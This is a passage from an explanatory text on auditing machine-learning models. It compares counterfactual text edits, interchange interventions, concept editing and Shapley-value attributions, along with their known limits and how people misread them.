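| Matching with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching estimates the effect of a higher degree on an applicant's rating by finding the most similar applicant with that degree in a set of existing texts and comparing the two ratings. It doesn't edit any text, so an auditor with only stored texts, annotations and outputs could use it. The best version measures similarity with a network trained to predict the same label as the model under study. Its error was much lower for DeBERTa-v3, a fine-tuned model (0.16), than for GPT-4o (0.48).

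On CEBaB, an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, edits by language models outperformed matching. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because people wrote CEBaB's reference texts by editing the originals, and language models imitate such edits well. In the new benchmark, an edit also has to reproduce the changes in other concepts. The best prompt specified which concepts to keep fixed and which could change, but an editor still can't determine how much the latter would change under the equations.

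Edits score low partly because the benchmark measures total effects. An auditor may instead want to know whether a rating changes when only the applicant's gender changes and her education stays the same. An edit that leaves education alone is then the right experiment, although the benchmark would count its difference from the total effect as an error.

Every method, even the best, missed at least one of the three most important concepts in a comparison across selected models and tasks. For GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, the correct list was work experience, education and race. Matching with the fine-tuned network replaced race with age, and language-model edits replaced it with socioeconomic status.

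Toker and colleagues used the same counterfactual texts to measure how strongly each model responds to demographic concepts, by adding up the absolute changes in its predicted probabilities. They found that the two models without task-specific training, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, generally responded less than the fine-tuned ones, and suspect that developers had trained them to ignore such concepts. When the applicant's race changed, GPT-4o's ratings shifted by 0.42 and those of the fine-tuned models by 0.52 to 0.74. But in the workplace violence task, GPT-4o responded to race more than any other model, with a shift of 0.72. The researchers' explanation remains a guess because they did not compare versions of GPT-4o from before and after any such training.

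### Exchanging internal activations

A developer can use an interchange intervention to test whether a network represents a macro-level feature internally and uses it. The developer runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the resulting output matches the prediction of a simple causal model.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give the example of a language model that adds two-digit numbers. The hypothesis is that part of the network stores whether to carry a one. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry because 7 + 5 = 12, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. The test has three steps:

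1. Run the network on 30 + 47 and record the activations that supposedly store the carry.
2. Run it on 17 + 25, replacing the same activations with the recorded ones.
3. Check the answer. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 32 instead of 42.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the predicted answer. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can solve every ordinary test problem and still score low on this measure, because it may reach the right answers in some other way. The same procedure could test a hypothesis about wing shape by copying activations from a run on a photograph of a pointed wing into a run on a photograph of a rounded one.

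The main difficulty is finding the right part of the network, since any set of activations in any layer is a candidate. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares ways of searching. One method selects individual neurons, which Mueller and colleagues define as single numbers in a layer's output. Others first convert these numbers into new features, using principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) or a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a long list of features, most of which are zero. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns directions in the activations, using the causal model to decide which work best.

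These are the interchange intervention accuracies for Llama-3.1, in per cent. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the best layer's accuracy.

| Method | Position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carrying a one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
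| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole layer output | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS generally did best, which Mueller and colleagues find unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its features from the causal model. Autoencoder features were no better than neurons, although they were developed partly to find interpretable units. The evidence for a variable that represents carrying a one was weak in Llama-3.1, and results for Gemma-2, the other model tested, were no better than chance. These networks may not use such a variable, or they may store it in a form that none of the methods can find, so a failed search doesn't prove that a feature is unused.

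The benchmark's second part tests methods for finding circuits, sets of connections that are enough to reproduce a network's behaviour on a task. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients generally did best. A circuit shows where the computation happens, but it doesn't identify the macro-level features involved.

The choice of input pairs affects what an interchange intervention can show. In the lighting example, copying a whole layer from a photograph with distinct markings would usually copy greater brightness too, and the score would rise. Mueller and colleagues use pairs chosen to separate the variables. For cities, half of the questions are about the attribute they exchange, and half are about another attribute, for which the answer should stay the same. A method that copies too much information fails the second half.

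Two further limits matter for an audit. Mueller and colleagues excluded cases the model originally got wrong, which are often the ones an auditor wants to explain. Copying activations avoids inventing values, but it can still combine values that never occur together, just as marginal removal can create off-distribution inputs.

### Editing a concept inside a trained network

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, set a concept inside a network without a second input. They want a doctor to be able to correct an X-ray classifier, for example by telling it that a patient has fluid in the lung. Their method needs a small set of images with annotated concepts:

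1. Train a probe, which is a second model that predicts the concepts from the activations z of one layer.
2. Look for new activations z′ that stay close to z but make the probe predict the concept values the doctor has chosen.
3. Feed z′ through the rest of the network to get a new output.

The second step minimises

λ · (error of the probe's prediction from z′) + (distance between z and z′)

where a larger λ gives more weight to matching the chosen values.

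A probe learns associations, so it can reintroduce confounding by the hidden common cause. Suppose a layer of the bird classifier stores only brightness, U. Brightness and the distinctness of the markings have a correlation of 0.8, so the best linear probe predicts the markings as 0.8·U. To set this prediction to 1, the method has to raise brightness to 1.25. For a photograph of average brightness, the score 10·U then rises from 0 to 12.5, although changing the bird's markings would not affect the score.

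Laguna and colleagues instead judge their interventions by intervenability, the average reduction in the model's prediction error when someone supplies concept values, usually the correct ones. This measures whether a doctor's corrections improve the predictions, but not how much the original network relied on the concept. In the lighting example, supplying the markings could improve a prediction simply because markings are associated with the species.

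They also fine-tune networks to respond better to these corrections. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than did concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts and then calculate the output only from those. Fine-tuning changes how a classifier uses the concepts, so interventions on the fine-tuned version don't explain decisions the original classifier has already made.

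## Checking an attribution before relying on it

Explaining the wrong version of a model is one of several mistakes that don't show in a finished list of attributions. An analyst can catch many of them by working through six checks, starting with the one that takes the least work.

### Name the value function and the reference data

"The SHAP value of education" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the removal method and the reference data. For the applicant with a credit score of 15, education gets 0 points under marginal removal and 4 under conditional removal. Income's marginal attribution is 10 · (1.5 − mean income), which is 15 if the reference group is all applicants, whose mean income is 0, but 5 if it is a group with a mean of 1.

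Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting additive attributions, and illustrate it with a model that predicts loan defaults:

| Item to report | Their example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Boosted trees; probability of default for one record |
| 2. Features, grouping and display | 14 columns of the table |
| 3. Reference data | 1,000 training records |
| 4. Value function | Marginal |
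| 5. Path or sampling of feature sets | Exact TreeSHAP algorithm |
| 6. Axioms satisfied | The Shapley axioms |
| 7. Approximation error | None, because the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity check | Little similarity to attributions from a model with random weights |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 under small random changes to the inputs |
| 10. Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

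For item 8, the analyst gives the model random weights and recomputes the attributions. If the attributions hardly change, they don't depend on what the model has learned. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict how the output changes when the inputs change. The entry for item 7 is a little too favorable, because another set of 1,000 reference records would give slightly different values.

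The checklist has no item for a causal graph because Sarpong and Commey treat causal explanation methods as largely outside their scope. Anyone reporting causal Shapley values should also state the graph, the evidence for it, and whether the target is Ŷ or Y.

### Confirm that the values add up

Shapley values should add up to f(x) − v(∅), which is 15 for the applicant. A different total can mean that the estimate is too rough or that the software explained another output. Many tools explain a classifier's log odds instead of its probability. If the log odds rise from 0 to 2, the attributions should add up to 2, although the probability rises by only 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88.

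A correct total is weak evidence that an attribution is right, because swapping the values for education and income wouldn't change the total. *Causal SHAP* rescales its values to reach the right total and can reverse their signs in the process. The values in cc-Shapley and the feature credits in Shapley Flow don't have to add up to that total, so this check doesn't apply to them.

### Test on a function with a known answer

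The analyst can test the software by keeping the same data and replacing the model with a simple formula. If the formula is 10·X₂, which depends only on income, marginal removal should attribute 0 to the applicant's education and 15 to her income. If education receives a nonzero attribution, the software may be using conditional removal, or it may contain an error.

A linear formula won't reveal mistakes in handling interactions, so a second test should include an interaction. For example, if the formula multiplies two independent inputs that each have a mean of 0, each input should get half of the output.

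### Compare conditional and marginal values

A large gap between conditional and marginal values means that the result depends on how the analyst treats correlated features. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, locate the source of the gap by splitting each conditional value into two parts. Suppose that the features in S come before feature i in an order, and those in R come after it. Feature i's contribution is then the sum of

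model part = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S] − E[f(X) | x_S]

dependence part = E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S, xᵢ] − E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S]

This is the split into direct and indirect parts that Heskes and colleagues made, with conditioning in place of intervention. The dependence part comes from what xᵢ reveals about the later features. Averaging over all orders gives the two parts of the Shapley value. For the second lender's formula, 5·X₁ + 10·X₂, the applicant's score of 20 divides as follows:

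| Feature | Marginal value | Conditional value | Model part | Dependence part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Income | 15 | 14 | 11 | 3 |

The model part differs from the marginal value. When education comes first, its model part is 5. When income comes first, the expected education for an income of 1.5 is 1.2, so her actual education of 1 contributes 5 · (1 − 1.2) = −1. The average of the two is 2. An input that the formula doesn't use always has a model part of 0.

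Michiels and colleagues apply the split to a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are past reoffending and race in a court example, and high heart rate and obesity in a hospital example. Each input equals 1 in half of cases, and the two agree in 70% of cases. When both equal 1, the second input (race or obesity) gets a model part of 0 and a dependence part of 0.1.

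The paper concludes that the convict can see that the model has no racial bias and that the patient can see a reason to lose weight. Both conclusions go too far. An auditor concerned about redlining would want to investigate the 0.1 attributed to race, and losing weight lowers the predicted risk only if obesity causes the high heart rate. The dependence part of the attribution would be the same if a hidden common cause linked the two.

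Attribution methods also disagree, often sharply. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend first checking that the methods explain the same output and features, then comparing their value functions and reference data, and then measuring the approximation error. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these steps.

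### Vary the graph and make the change

For causal attributions, the analyst should repeat the calculation with every plausible causal graph. If a conclusion holds under only one of these graphs, it is no more credible than that graph.

The last check is to make the change that seems to follow from the explanation and run the model again. Sarpong and Commey report that some published papers claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. For the first lender's applicant, income has an attribution of 15 points, but another unit of income would add only 10 to the prediction.

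Raising a feature that has a positive attribution can even lower the model's output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues, considers the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1, whose output is 2, gets an attribution of +2. She might then try to raise x, but 2 is the model's maximum output, and at x = 2 her output would fall to 1.

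Overwriting the input is enough to check a claim about the program. To check a claim about a change in the world, the analyst also has to recompute every feature that the change affects.

### Opposite models with the same attribution

An attribution can pass the checks on its calculation and still be useless for the question at hand. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and consider the models f(x) = x and f(x) = −x at x = 0. Both models output 0 at this point and 0 on average, so the attribution to x is 0 in both. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Changing the removal rule doesn't change the attributions because there is only one feature.

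Other attributions are just as ambiguous. Let b(x) be 0 between −0.5 and 0.5 and rise by 8 per unit outside that range, so that its average is 1. Adding b(x) to either model changes the attribution but not the behaviour near 0:

| Model | Average output | Output at 0 | Attribution | Slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −x | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| x + b(x) | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −x + b(x) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

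Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, prove a general version. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output.
- **Linearity:** If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

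The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are typically rich enough.

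Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the attributions alone. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model of one kind, and the sensitivity the lowest for any model of the other kind. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin instead of using the attributions gives a sum of exactly 1. The theorem is about what users can infer from methods that have both properties. Such methods exist, although Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties.

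Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Conditional values violate this version of linearity when features are correlated, since education gets 4 points from a formula that ignores it. So the theorem doesn't cover conditional values in general, although they also fail in the one-feature example.

The theorem describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tables and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature within 10% of its range would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image tests used single pixels, so they don't show how well attributions for larger regions would work.

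### Why direct queries work

Running the model twice is enough to resolve the one-feature example. At x = 0.1, the model f(x) = x returns 0.1, and f(x) = −x returns −0.1. The theorem limits only what a user can infer from the attributions, so it does not apply to direct queries, which evaluate the model at the points the user is asking about.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random queries can detect whether a model responds to a feature, if there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. The test gives no false alarms, and its chance of missing a response falls towards zero with more queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten watermark pixels, about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output over 90% of the time, if the output can't change faster than the inputs.

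Shapley values are meant to explain why an output differs from the average, not to measure slopes. At x = 0 there is no difference to explain, so the calculation is defensible, but people often use the values to answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features and criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for not offering a clear alternative.

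### Does it make sense to add up contributions?

Kumar and colleagues also object to dividing an output into a sum of feature contributions. When a model multiplies independent inputs with means of 0, every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For example, if the two inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5, although the first is a hundred times larger than the second.

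They argue that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The average output is a poor point of comparison if no real case has it. People are also selective about causes. In one of their examples, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary.

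If removing a cause means making it absent, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The temperature correctly ranks first, but the values don't show that the wings would still have grown long with only one of the mutations.

Dropping the additivity axiom wouldn't help, since Young derived the same formula without it. Kumar and colleagues later proposed Shapley residuals, which measure how far a feature's separate contributions differ from their average. One example is f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent and have means of 0. When both inputs equal 1, the first contributes 1 on its own and 3 after the second, so its Shapley value is 2 and its residuals are −1 and +1. A large residual indicates an interaction that the Shapley value alone doesn't show.

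With conditional removal, correlation between the features also affects the residuals. Michiels and colleagues show that the residuals in this example disappear when the inputs are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, even though the interaction is still there.

### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) judge attributions by a logical standard. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

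*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two independent binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0. In the case to be explained, both inputs equal 1.

| Order | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
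| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| average | 0 | 0.25 |

Fixing x₁ guarantees the output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not, yet x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. The features are independent, so marginal and conditional removal give the same result.

Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common this is by examining all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one case. That percentage overstates how often the problem occurs, because each function has 16 cases and one is enough for it to count. Their counts imply that the problem occurred in about 10% of all cases, and that an irrelevant feature ranked first in about 0.16%.

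The word "irrelevant" also has a narrow meaning here. The model does use x₂ when x₁ = 0, and learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. The Shapley values correctly divide the difference from the average, but they don't identify what guarantees the output. Someone who took x₁'s Shapley value of 0 to mean that x₁ doesn't matter would still be badly misled, because x₁ is the only input that alters the output when changed alone. Changing the inputs one at a time and rerunning the model would reveal this.

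*Explainability is NOT a Game* concluded that using Shapley values for explanation is fundamentally flawed. Its revised version in *Communications of the ACM*, *Explainability is Not a Game*, instead criticises the existing definition of these scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. With this value function, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0 in the example.

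The new value function has its own drawbacks. It assigns zero to a set that determines the prediction in 99% of cases, whereas ICECREAM would give that set partial credit. For numerical outputs, the analyst must also decide how small a change to ignore.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the new rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. They also quote a defence of SHAP based on its contribution to discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations, and reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

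### How people use attributions

Even a correct attribution may not improve anyone's decisions. According to Kumar and colleagues, a 2019 experiment by Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* similarly reported in 2026 that reviewers became more confident but no more accurate.

Simpler models don't necessarily solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people saw a transparent model with only a few features. These people were better at predicting the model's outputs, but no better at following its advice when they should, and worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload.

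Experts also misread attributions. Many of the business papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed treated them as causal. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Passi and Jackson observed a company meeting where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. People may therefore scrutinize an attribution too little when it confirms what they already believe.
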